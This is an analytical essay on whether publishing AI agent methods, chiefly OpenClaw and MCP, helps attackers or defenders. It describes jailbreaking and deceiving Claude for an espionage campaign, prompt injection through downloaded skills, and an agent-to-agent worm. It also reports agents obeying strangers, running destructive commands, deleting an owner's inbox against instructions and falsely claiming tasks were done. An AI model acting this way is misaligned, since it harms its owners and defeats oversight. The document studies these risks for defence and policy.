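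Fang and colleagues did not publish their prompt, which was about a thousand tokens long, but offered it on request. OpenAI, which had seen their findings before publication, asked them not to release it, and they considered withholding such details normal practice in security research. The prompt may have mattered, since they guessed that it explained why their agent did much better than another team's. But they described the rest of the design, and a competent programmer could have written and tried many prompts at an average cost of $3.52 per attempt.

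Agents have since become much less dependent on published descriptions. In a follow-up study, teams of agents that shared information exploited flaws not yet made public, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The criminals planned to attack many targets, but errors in their implementation probably interfered, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The model could supply the exploit by then, but the criminals' own lack of skill seems to have hindered the attack.

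### An espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known attack by agents. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored them. They used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

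GTG-1002 wrote its own scaffold, which divided each attack into small tasks, handed them to several copies of Claude, kept track of progress over several days and combined the results. Nearly all the tools the agents used were ordinary security-testing programs that anyone can download. The group put its programming effort into connecting these tools to the model, partly through MCP.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, including mapping networks, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. The human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, when to use stolen passwords and which data to keep. In one example, the operators spent two to ten minutes directing one to four hours of Claude's work. They had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work, because Anthropic trains it to refuse to help with such attacks. They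 also had to check its results, because it overstated some findings and invented others, including passwords that did not work.

The GTG-1002 campaign did not depend on a published protocol. The group had the engineers to build its own scaffold, and a public one would mainly have saved time. It could not build the model, so it had to get one from a company that could monitor the group and close its accounts. The case therefore suggests that withholding methods would not prevent attacks by states, and it is poor evidence that publishing methods enables them.

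Several security experts doubted the report. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes researcher Daniel Card, who called it a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who did not believe the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. According to The Stack, Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

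Outsiders can't check the 80–90% estimate. It is also an awkward measure of autonomy, because the remaining 10–20% included the decisions to escalate each attack. But a much lower figure would not change the account of the group's scaffold and tools, and that account matters more for judging public methods.

A more practical complaint was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other victims recognise the same attacker. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them, defenders could not tell whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too. Anthropic had outlined the attackers' method but left out the information that defenders could have used most directly. Its next big report on misuse, in September 2026, included indicators for several groups.

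### Attack scaffolds that anyone can download

That later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), contains the most direct evidence that public methods now reach attackers. Anthropic found GTG-1002's way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also reports that free scaffolds built for attacking computers reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to write for itself.

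Some of the people who publish these scaffolds mean to help defenders. Mohammad Osama, who released one that can operate about 150 security tools, told iTnews that he wanted defenders and researchers to have the speed that attackers were beginning to acquire. Attackers then used his scaffold against Citrix Netscaler, according to the same article, *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*. Researchers saw at least 21 internet addresses running a different public scaffold during five weeks in January and February 2026, according to the security company Hadrian. Not every address necessarily represents an attack, because some of the users may have been testing their own systems. David Shipley of Beauceron Security, in an article reposted on longform.social, called it "irresponsible" to release such a capable tool to everyone.

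An attacker can also use a scaffold that nobody designed for attacks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking operator who ran DeepSeek's model in Hermes, one of the general-purpose scaffolds whose public code Grootendorst explains. After receiving an initial task in a May 2026 session, the agent tried a known flaw in one program, gave up, and chose a more promising flaw in another. It downloaded public attack code and looked for vulnerable systems. It found three systems running vulnerable versions of the second program, but they required a login that the attack could not bypass, and the session compromised nothing.

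The same operator succeeded when he worked by hand with conventional tools, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. This is not a fair comparison of human and agent, because they used different flaws against different targets. Unit 42 thinks the agent narrowly failed and would have succeeded against systems with weaker settings. But even with a free scaffold, free attack code and a model that complied with his requests, the operator still needed his own skill to succeed.

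How scarce skill remains is disputed. Anthropic claims in its September report that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and CyberScoop summarised the report as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers. One of the report's main examples is a group that included two Chinese undergraduates and whose agents found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. However, at least one member of the group was not a novice. He had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations at another.

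In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) give broader evidence from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They argue that the ability to chain many steps through a scaffold increasingly distinguishes the most dangerous attackers.

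A published scaffold may give weaker attackers what they lack. But this argument relies heavily on GTG-1002, which got the highest possible score while using no more techniques than some low-risk accounts. The score also doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Guru and colleagues found that most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious code, and only 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

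Attackers also work to get good models. Anthropic reports that one political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys to AI services. A criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but all failed. The thefts suggest that a leading model is harder to get than a scaffold, which an attacker can download. They don't prove that the thieves had no other way to get a model, because stolen keys also provide free computing and hide the thief's identity.

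### Systems built to repair flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge was the largest public effort to give defenders the same kind of agent. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the designs of the seven finalists, selected from 42 teams.

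In the final, each system ran for about 143 hours on copies of real programs where the organisers had planted flaws. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to produce an input that made the program misbehave, for instance by crashing. It then had to write a repair that left the program working. A repair earned three to six points and a proof only one or two, so the scoring favoured repair, which is the work defenders need most.

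ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws in all, so the systems found 86% and repaired 68%. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%.

By DARPA's figures, the semi-final systems had found 37% of the flaws a year earlier and repaired 25%. Better methods and models don't account for all of the improvement, because the rules also changed. In the final, a system could submit a repair for a flaw it hadn't found itself, which the semi-final rules didn't allow.

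The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. According to CyberScoop, they produced 11 repairs for the flaws in Java programs and none for those in C programs, so finding a flaw did not always lead to a repair.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per successful task, where a task could be a proof, a repair, a judgement on somebody else's warning or a report linking several of these. The seven teams together spent $359,000 and found 72 different flaws, planted and real, or about $5,000 per flaw. The cost per flaw is higher partly because all seven teams were searching the same programs. Neither figure includes the cost of two years of development.

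These defenders had enough money and access to models. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for models, but together the teams spent less than 40% of their combined budget, including only $82,000 on models. Some did well with models that anyone could rent. Theori, which came third, mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided expensive reasoning models and broke the work into small steps instead. The method and the expertise to develop it were scarcer, and prize money paid for both.

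DARPA then had the systems released openly, four immediately and the other three over the following weeks, as The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) reports. DARPA also paid the finalists to use them on important software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One of the systems, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects since the competition, according to a summary of a post by OpenSSF. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, now has a group to host and develop the tools.

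These real benefits are weaker evidence for publication than they look, because the teams that built the systems found the 83 flaws themselves and could have done the same work with private code. The case for releasing the code depends on what other defenders do with it, and there is much less evidence about that. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that some operators declined because they trusted their own staff and others could not get permission.

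### Successes that nobody reports

An attacker who used one of DARPA's released systems, or any other public method, to find a flaw would have no reason to announce it, so the available evidence understates how much attackers use these methods. Unit 42 learned about the operator with the Hermes agent only because the agent started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed his tools, target lists and logs to the internet. A more careful attacker, or one whose agent didn't make that mistake, might have gone undetected.

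Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, using a scaffold downloaded from the internet, doesn't appear in any company's records. The known cases therefore overrepresent attackers who were careless or who used a model from a company that monitored its users. These cases probably make public methods look less useful to attackers than they are.

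Reports of misuse can also overstate the threat. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are the most notable it found, not typical misuse, and security companies have products to sell. The growth in serious misuse is also uncertain. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their year and 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

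Defenders' successes are also hard to count. A repaired flaw goes into a public list, but nobody can observe any break-in the repair prevented, or know whether an attacker would ever have found the flaw. Comparing the 83 flaws the finalists found with a handful of confirmed intrusions would therefore be a poor way to judge which side gained more.

### Why defenders may gain less from the same text

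An attacker can use a new method the day it appears and needs only one unprepared victim. A defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and get everyone who runs the program to install it. Installation is often the slowest step, and Shevlane and Dafoe count it among the factors that determine whether publication helps. Operators of critical infrastructure run heavily customised equipment on which repairs are hard to test and sometimes impossible to install.

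Suppose that 1,000 organisations use a program with a newly announced flaw. Six hundred install the repair after 5 days, 300 after 30 days and 100 after 200 days. Attackers need 10 days to turn the announcement into a working attack, or 2 days with a public agent method. For each group, the table shows the total number of days that its organisations remain unprotected after a working attack exists. The figures are invented.

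| Situation | Fastest 600 | Middle 300 | Slowest 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public method | 0 | 6,000 | 19,000 | 25,000 |
| Only attackers use the method | 1,800 | 8,400 | 19,800 | 30,000 |
| The fastest group also uses it and patches in 1 day | 0 | 8,400 | 19,800 | 28,200 |
| The middle group uses it too and patches in 15 days | 0 | 3,900 | 19,800 | 23,700 |

Publication reduces total exposure here only if both the fastest and middle groups adopt the method. The slowest organisations are worse off in every case. Adoption cuts exposure by 4,500 days in the middle group and 1,800 in the fastest, but the fastest group is most likely to read about new methods and try them.

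The table starts with a flaw that is already public, and this starting point favours attackers. If maintainers use an agent to find and fix a flaw before they release a program, users don't need to install a patch. Repairing a widely used open-source package can also protect organisations that have never heard of the method, because their suppliers' products include the package. These organisations still have to wait for the supplier's update, and meanwhile the published repair can show attackers where to look.

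Agents can also make defences stop working sooner. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite it until the products no longer detected it. Publishing a list of an attacker's digital traces then protects other people for less time. But this group built its own system, so withholding public methods would not have stopped it.

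The main reply to the case for secrecy is that if nobody published, the most capable attackers would keep their scaffolds, while the weakest defenders would have nothing comparable or would have to pay for a private service. GTG-1002 and the Russian-speaking group had the people to build what they needed, but most of the organisations they might attack do not. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with a leading commercial model and find only trivial bugs. He was comparing a rival product with his own company's free one, but the difference in price matters to a small organisation.

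The reply is much weaker for attackers who could not have built a scaffold themselves. Secrecy might have kept the method from some of them, at least for a while. Each attacker who gets the method can attack the same poorly defended organisations.

It also assumes that defenders can use what others publish. A small hospital with nobody to run a flaw-finding system gains nothing from its code, but it may gain a good deal if somebody else runs the system for it. Trail of Bits does this in a project with the American health department to find flaws in medical devices. The project has fixed many flaws by working with the hospitals' suppliers. It needed a newly built system because the competition version was not designed to read the devices' software in the form it comes in.

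## Whether safeguards travel with a copied method

The strongest argument that publishing lowers risk is that a small hospital, which can't run a system for finding flaws, could still benefit from a public protocol whose author had already made the agent safe to run. People will build agents whether or not anyone publishes a good guide, and if they improvise, they will make thousands of different mistakes, most of which nobody will look for. If they start from one documented method instead, its authors can choose cautious default settings for everyone, outsiders can read the code and report flaws, and a single repair can protect every copy.

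This argument holds only if the defaults are safe, enough competent outsiders review the code, and people who copy the method keep its safeguards, read its warnings and install its fixes. Someone also has to be able to deliver those fixes, so the argument suits maintained software much better than a document. OpenClaw's developers can release a new version, but Ball can't fix an agent that a reader typed in from his tutorial last year.

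OpenClaw is a good test of the argument, and a favourable one, because it has advantages that few protocols can expect. Since its release in November 2025, it has had hundreds of contributors, help from large companies and a great deal of scrutiny.

### Steinberger's defence

By April 2026, the OpenClaw project claimed more than three million users, according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. Internet scans found tens of thousands of installations in the same months, but scans can detect only installations that accept connections from the public internet, and careful owners block those connections. The percentages that security companies publish therefore describe some of the least careful owners, not OpenClaw's users in general.

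Peter Steinberger, who made OpenClaw, denies releasing it too early. He told Bloomberg that he builds "fully in the open", so anyone can take part from the start, and that the many contributors were helping to improve its security. He blamed the main breaches on users who hadn't read the guidelines, and said the project was for technically skilled people who understood the risks. He told AFP that he had deliberately not made OpenClaw simpler so people would stop and read about those risks first.

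Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks replied that expecting users to create their own safeguards was "pretty unrealistic", because people try a new tool before they ask how to protect their data. She and Steinberger disagree about who should be responsible, but both think many owners don't read the warnings.

OpenClaw grew despite being hard to install, and version 2.0, released by the end of August 2026, made installation somewhat easier by postponing complicated configuration. This comes from ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register.

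### Whether the defaults were safe

Early on, the security company SecurityScorecard reported that OpenClaw by default listened for connections on every network available to its computer, including the public internet. The company argued that such a powerful tool should by default accept connections only from the same machine, according to Techzine.

Even owners who avoided that mistake could be at risk. In February 2026, Oasis Security reported a flaw that let a malicious website take over an agent on a visitor's computer, even if the visitor had set a password and closed the agent to outside connections. Oasis describes the vulnerable set-up as "just the bare OpenClaw gateway, running exactly as documented" in The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026).

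OpenClaw's defaults also failed to stop an experimental attack that spread from one agent to another. In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in an isolated network. The attack succeeded in 64.5% of 1,800 trials across four models. OpenClaw already offered ways to restrict commands and file access and to isolate the agent, but owners had to turn them on. The trials don't show how far the attack would spread among real agents, which have different settings and contacts.

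Some safeguards are still optional. ClawBeat reports that version 2.0 includes a new sandbox, an isolated area for running untrusted code, but leaves it off by default. The new version also stores passwords and keys separately, but doesn't encrypt them.

Stricter defaults would make the agent less useful. The expert Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that agents become more fun and more dangerous as their owners give them more access. OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* acknowledges that some of its security work left ordinary users with fewer features. An open project is also less able to enforce strict settings than a closed one, because anyone who dislikes them can publish a looser copy.

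### Owners who remove the safeguards

The Bau Lab, which has written cheerfully about its own OpenClaw agents, also took part in the best-known test of what can go wrong with them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and access to a chat server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus. Twenty AI researchers used the agents for two weeks in February 2026 and tried to make them misbehave.

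The study describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used up computing resources without limit. They also passed unsafe practices to one another, and one case ended in a partial takeover of the system. Several times, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

In one case, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner asked an agent called Ash to keep a fictional password secret, then pressed it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its whole email account and did so after she confirmed. Ash lost access to its mail, but nobody had reliably checked that the secret was gone.

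OpenClaw replied that the researchers had switched off the guardrails and then presented the results as normal. Each agent is meant to serve one trusted person, and anyone who shares an agent with strangers also shares its access to files and commands. Shapira and colleagues say they departed from the default settings and ignored OpenClaw's security recommendations. They gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line, but ran each one on its own isolated virtual machine, away from personal computers.

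The study therefore can't show how OpenClaw behaves with its default settings or how often these failures happen. It aimed only to establish that they can happen. But it is relevant to whether people who copy a method keep its safeguards, because these researchers knew about the recommendations and set them aside to study agents that many people could talk to. Other people want shared agents too, and version 2.0 now lets several users work with one agent in a shared session.

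Ordinary owners have also lost control of their agents outside such experiments. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, told Bloomberg that his agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts after he gave it access to iMessage. He then fixed his own copy of the code. He could do this because the code was open, but a private fix doesn't help other users until its author shares it.

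Krebs on Security (2026) reports Summer Yue's account of an AI agent that began deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on. Her safeguard was only an instruction to the model, not a technical block on deletion.

Other owners never set up safeguards. James Wilson, an editor at the security programme Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on personal devices without isolating it. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, quickly found hundreds of control panels on the public internet. A badly configured panel could let a stranger read every password and key the agent used.

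Early in 2026, an attacker tampered with an official update of Cline, an AI coding assistant, so that it installed the AI agent OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Better documentation could not have helped owners who didn't know OpenClaw was installed.

### Skills from strangers

OpenClaw's users can add abilities to an agent by downloading skills from a public library called ClawHub. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* reports that ClawHub did not filter or moderate uploads in its early months. O'Reilly demonstrated how easily an attacker could use it to reach other people's agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* links to a report of hundreds of malicious add-ons for cryptocurrency trading.

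A skill can be dangerous without containing a conventional virus, because its written instructions can trick the model into sending out private data. Such hidden instructions, known as prompt injection, can also reach an agent through an email or a web page. The security company Snyk found a risk of prompt injection in 36% of the available skills, according to CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). Those skills were not necessarily malicious, since an honest skill can also expose an agent to hostile text.

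ClawHub added moderation later. By March 2026, it scanned uploads for malware but didn't require anyone to review the code. In a post with figures up to the end of April, OpenClaw said its team had closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month. The library was getting more attention, but the automatic scanner was imprecise, since about 460 of those issues were appeals from authors whose skills it had wrongly marked as suspicious.

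Steinberger could have released OpenClaw without a skill library, or allowed only skills that somebody had checked. Malicious skills are therefore a better argument for moderating downloads than for keeping the agent's code secret.

### How fast the repairs came

OpenClaw's developers often fixed serious flaws quickly. At the end of January, they fixed one that could let an attacker take control of an agent after one click on a malicious link, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). After hearing about the flaw that Oasis Security found, they fixed it within 24 hours.

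*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories, or formal notices of flaws, between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 arrived in the last 12 days of February, while the developers were still merging the earlier fixes. By 15 May the total was 602, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, new advisories slowed from about 12 a day in late February to between four and five a day from mid-April to mid-May.

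OpenClaw reports that it received 1,309 advisories between 10 January and 30 April. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 reported as critical. Some of the invalid reports listed an agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although agents are designed to do this. The developers were judging their own product, but the figures show that public review finds real flaws and also creates a lot of work for maintainers.

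Publishing code also doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort wrote in February that millions of people were running OpenClaw but very few had audited it. His company, AISLE, had used its own AI system to find and fix 15 flaws in a couple of weeks. AISLE sells this kind of service, so it benefits from saying that others neglected the work. Still, its fixes are direct evidence for the public-review argument, because an outside company probably couldn't have made them without the source code.

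OpenClaw attracted much of this help because it was famous. SecurityWeek reports that Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and that the project began moving to a foundation with OpenAI's financial and technical support. Nvidia contributed engineers, and Tencent supplied full-time maintainers. An obscure protocol would be equally open to inspection in theory, but people might not inspect it.

In September 2026, a more thorough review by Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's competition, confirmed 24 flaws, of which it rated two as high severity and none as critical. The developers repaired all those that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's own announcement. Recurring problems included permissions that didn't carry over between the steps of a task and long-running agents that could keep using access their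 owner had withdrawn.

The audit was part of a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The programme proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects in its first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). But the auditor was not fully independent of OpenAI, OpenClaw's main backer. OpenAI was also in talks to buy Trail of Bits, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*.

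Flaws have continued to appear since the announcement. Within a week, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a high-severity flaw in OpenClaw's add-on for the messaging service Slack. In November, Perry's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (2026) still described the program as a major security challenge for companies.

### How many owners installed them

Releasing a fix quickly protects only the people who install it. In early February, less than two weeks after the fix for the malicious-link flaw, 78% of the installations that SecurityScorecard found on the public internet were still running older versions, according to HEAL Security. Some owners may have updated later.

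It is hard to tell whether owners became more careful after that, because the counts of exposed installations come from different companies and methods.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the count | Installations on the public internet |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 |
| February peak | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 |
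| By August | Reports cited in *ASTELD* | More than 500,000 |

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by 53% after the public warnings, but it compares the February peak from one company's scans with the March count from another's. Censys's own counts nearly tripled between January and March, although it also changed its search. *OpenClaw in the Wild* (Censys, 2026) reports that most of the installations found in January prompted users for an access token, so a stranger who found one couldn't necessarily use it.

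The later figures are no clearer. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports that attackers could take over more than 15,000 of the 500,000 exposed installations (about 3%) through known flaws. SecurityScorecard had earlier put the number at 12,812 of the 40,214 it counted (about 32%). The share may have fallen a great deal, or the difference may come from how each source counted.

Official warnings also had limited reach. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that improper use of OpenClaw could lead to attacks and data leaks, and urged organisations to check their installations and limit network access. SlashGear's *The Hottest New AI Agent Is Here* reports that the ministry did not ban OpenClaw. In March, Chinese authorities restricted its use on office devices in government agencies and state-run companies. CyberDesserts reports that about half of the installations Censys found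 at the end of that month were on Chinese cloud services, where the restrictions did not cover start-ups and individual developers. Meanwhile, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw.

Better evidence on updates comes from Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. For each of five known flaws, *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet addresses running versions older than the fix. Depending on the flaw, only 0.43% to 2.90% of those addresses had moved to a fixed version by 13 February 2026. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared from the scans. Another 882 to 1,796 addresses per flaw appeared during the study already running a version without the fix.

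Some owners who disappeared may have updated and then hidden their installations, so the true update rate could be higher. An old version also isn't always open to attack. But the new installations are a serious problem for the safe-defaults argument, because they started from a copy that lacked a fix that had already been published. An old tutorial or a saved download can keep spreading a flaw after the maintainers have fixed it.

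### Copies that other companies change

Companies can also build their own products from a public method, but their customers can infer little about the safety of those products from the safety of the original. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes 205 tests in which somebody asked an agent to carry out part of an attack. OpenClaw failed 19% of the tests overall. MaxClaw, a version from the Chinese company MiniMax, failed 16%, and versions from four other companies failed between 30% and 55%.

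The products ran on different models, so the overall figures don't isolate the effect of the companies' changes. When run on the same model, Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw failed 8% of the tests that involved moving from one computer to another within a network, while KimiClaw, Moonshot AI's version, failed 67%. KimiClaw did worse even though its web interface had an additional filter that blocked messages containing certain sensitive terms. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to KimiClaw's deeper use of tools and more permissive scaffold. The 205 tests cover 13 kinds of attack, an average of about 16 each, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

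### The same problem in a communication standard

A public method can also outgrow its safeguards when large companies adopt it. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, which Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP was originally meant to let Claude's desktop application use local files and simple tools, according to *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025). Within a year, OpenAI had adopted it, Microsoft was building it into Windows, and people were using it to access email, payment systems and company databases.

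The standard later added a system for checking that a connection has permission to use a particular account. Samuel Colvin, who helps maintain the standard's Python code, told Olvera that the standard's designers could have been more deliberate about this. Many of the servers that connect tools to models were slow to add the new checks, so improving the standard did not immediately improve the products that used it.

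Colvin also thought critics were impatient, since the changes were coming much faster than they do for most standards. Google, Microsoft and independent developers were working together on shared security features, which would have been much harder if each had kept its own private way of connecting tools. That was in September 2025, and the standard has had another year to mature since. The delay still matters to anyone publishing a protocol, because people may adopt it for more dangerous jobs before its author has designed the safeguards those jobs need.

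### Shared weaknesses and shared repairs

When many people use the same method, an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them, but a maintainer who fixes it can protect everyone who installs the fix. Which matters more depends largely on how many people install it and how much work it takes to attack each new design.

Suppose 10,000 people run agents, and each design has one serious flaw that an attacker can find with a week's work. If the owners use 1,000 improvised designs, with ten people on each, the attacker can reach 520 agents in a year. If they all use one public design, the attacker can reach every unrepaired agent after one week. If 22% of owners have installed the repair, as in SecurityScorecard's early figures, 7,800 agents remain open to attack. The shared design does better than the improvised ones only if about 95% of owners install the repair before the attacker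 finds the flaw. Apart from the 22%, these numbers are invented.

Variety protects people here only because the attacker has limited time. If AI tools cut the week of work each design takes to an hour, an attacker running them day and night could get through all 1,000 designs in about six weeks and reach all 10,000 agents. The improvised designs would then be worse than the shared one, since nobody maintains them. Better attack tools therefore strengthen the case for a well-maintained public method, although they also give owners less time to update.

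The calculation also assumes that different designs have different flaws. Many agents share a weakness because they run on similar models, which can mistake hostile text for instructions. Zhang and colleagues expect their attack to work against any system with an architecture like OpenClaw's. Improvising another agent of that kind would give its owner little protection.

### Which harms come from openness

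Much of what went wrong with OpenClaw could have happened with any popular agent. The programmer Simon Willison warns that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can read private information, receives text from untrusted sources and can send messages out. A closed agent with the same access has the same weakness, and it could also have deleted Yue's inbox.

Other failures came from letting people run the software themselves. Someone who runs their own copy can expose its control panel or ignore an update, even if the code is secret. A company that hosts an open method can avoid some of these failures. KimiClaw and MaxClaw both run OpenClaw in the cloud, where one operator can update every customer's agent. But KimiClaw's test results show that central control doesn't guarantee a cautious scaffold.

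Openness contributed more directly to the risk when people removed safeguards, published altered versions or kept using copies that nobody could withdraw. It also made it easy for the attacker who tampered with Cline to install OpenClaw on other people's computers. But it also let AISLE fix the shared code and Boyd fix his own.

The largest effect of releasing OpenClaw as open source may have been to increase the number of people running agents. SlashGear considers the release a major reason for OpenClaw's rapid spread. Some of the people who installed it because it was free and popular might otherwise have used a closed product or no agent, so OpenClaw could be safer than most improvised agents and still have increased the total number of accidents. Security companies have mostly counted flaws and exposed machines, and neither count can show whether accidents increased as a result.

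## What can still be controlled once a method has been copied

Nobody can withdraw OpenClaw. By March 2026, GitHub users had made about 51,000 copies of its code, and those copies would survive if the project closed.

A copied method does nothing until somebody runs it. A running agent needs a model, a computer and usually money, and its software has flaws. Model companies, hosting companies, payment firms and security researchers can therefore still stop some agents after publication. If they can do this well, publishing a dangerous protocol is a less serious mistake.

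### Access to models

Companies that keep their models' weights private, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have the most direct control. An agent sends a request to its model at every step, so the company can inspect the requests and can stop the agent mid-task by refusing them or closing the account.

Determined users can get around this by stealing another customer's key, splitting a harmful job into innocent-looking requests, or moving to a less careful company. They can also use a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse. AISI found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested. Some companies have made jailbreaking much harder. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. Protections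 against other kinds of misuse were often weaker.

This control doesn't work for open-weight models, because people who run the model on their own computers have no account to close. They can also cheaply undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests and switch off any monitoring software, and the developer can't fix copies that other people have.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has made this a practical problem. Criminals used to buy stolen keys and jailbreaks from one another. Roye Bass, a ransomware researcher at the security company Halcyon, says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that they can now download the model and build their own tools. The article also reports that much of the AI-written attack code found so far isn't very good, and that attackers aren't yet skilled enough to do what they want to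 do.

### How far open-weight models trail

AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The four-month figure comes from an index of general tests, while the eight-month figure is an upper bound based on METR's time horizons. AISI suggests the figures may differ because open models do worse on long tasks or because their developers concentrate on the best-known tests. The eight-month figure is probably the better guide for agents, which have to work through long tasks.

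Later evidence also points to a gap of a few months. CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had similar cyber abilities to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on that measure. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 came close to the leading closed models on several agent tests and slightly beat them on some. Axios reports that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said his company will probably have an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year, though this is a developer's prediction about its own product.

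A lag of this length gives defenders some time to find and repair flaws with the newest closed models before attackers can download anything as good. But the lag protects people only from harms that require the newest models. If last year's models could already run a certain fraud, an open-weight model can probably run it now, however far ahead the best closed model is. For each harm, the important date is when an open-weight model first becomes good enough to cause it, because no model company can take the ability away after that.

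### Servers, payments and shared flaws

Someone who downloads a model still has to run it on a computer, so hosting companies keep some of the control that model companies lose. A host can shut down a server once it learns that an agent there is doing harm, but it may never find out. An agent that rents access to a model uses little computing power and looks much like any other web program that calls a language model. An agent that runs its own model is easier to notice, because the model needs powerful processors and copying it transfers a lot of data.

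An agent therefore has trouble escaping both model companies and hosting companies at once. A model company can cut off an agent that rents its model, and a hosting company has a better chance of noticing an agent that runs its own. Smaller models weaken this protection because they need less hardware, and neither kind of company can do much about an agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's home computer.

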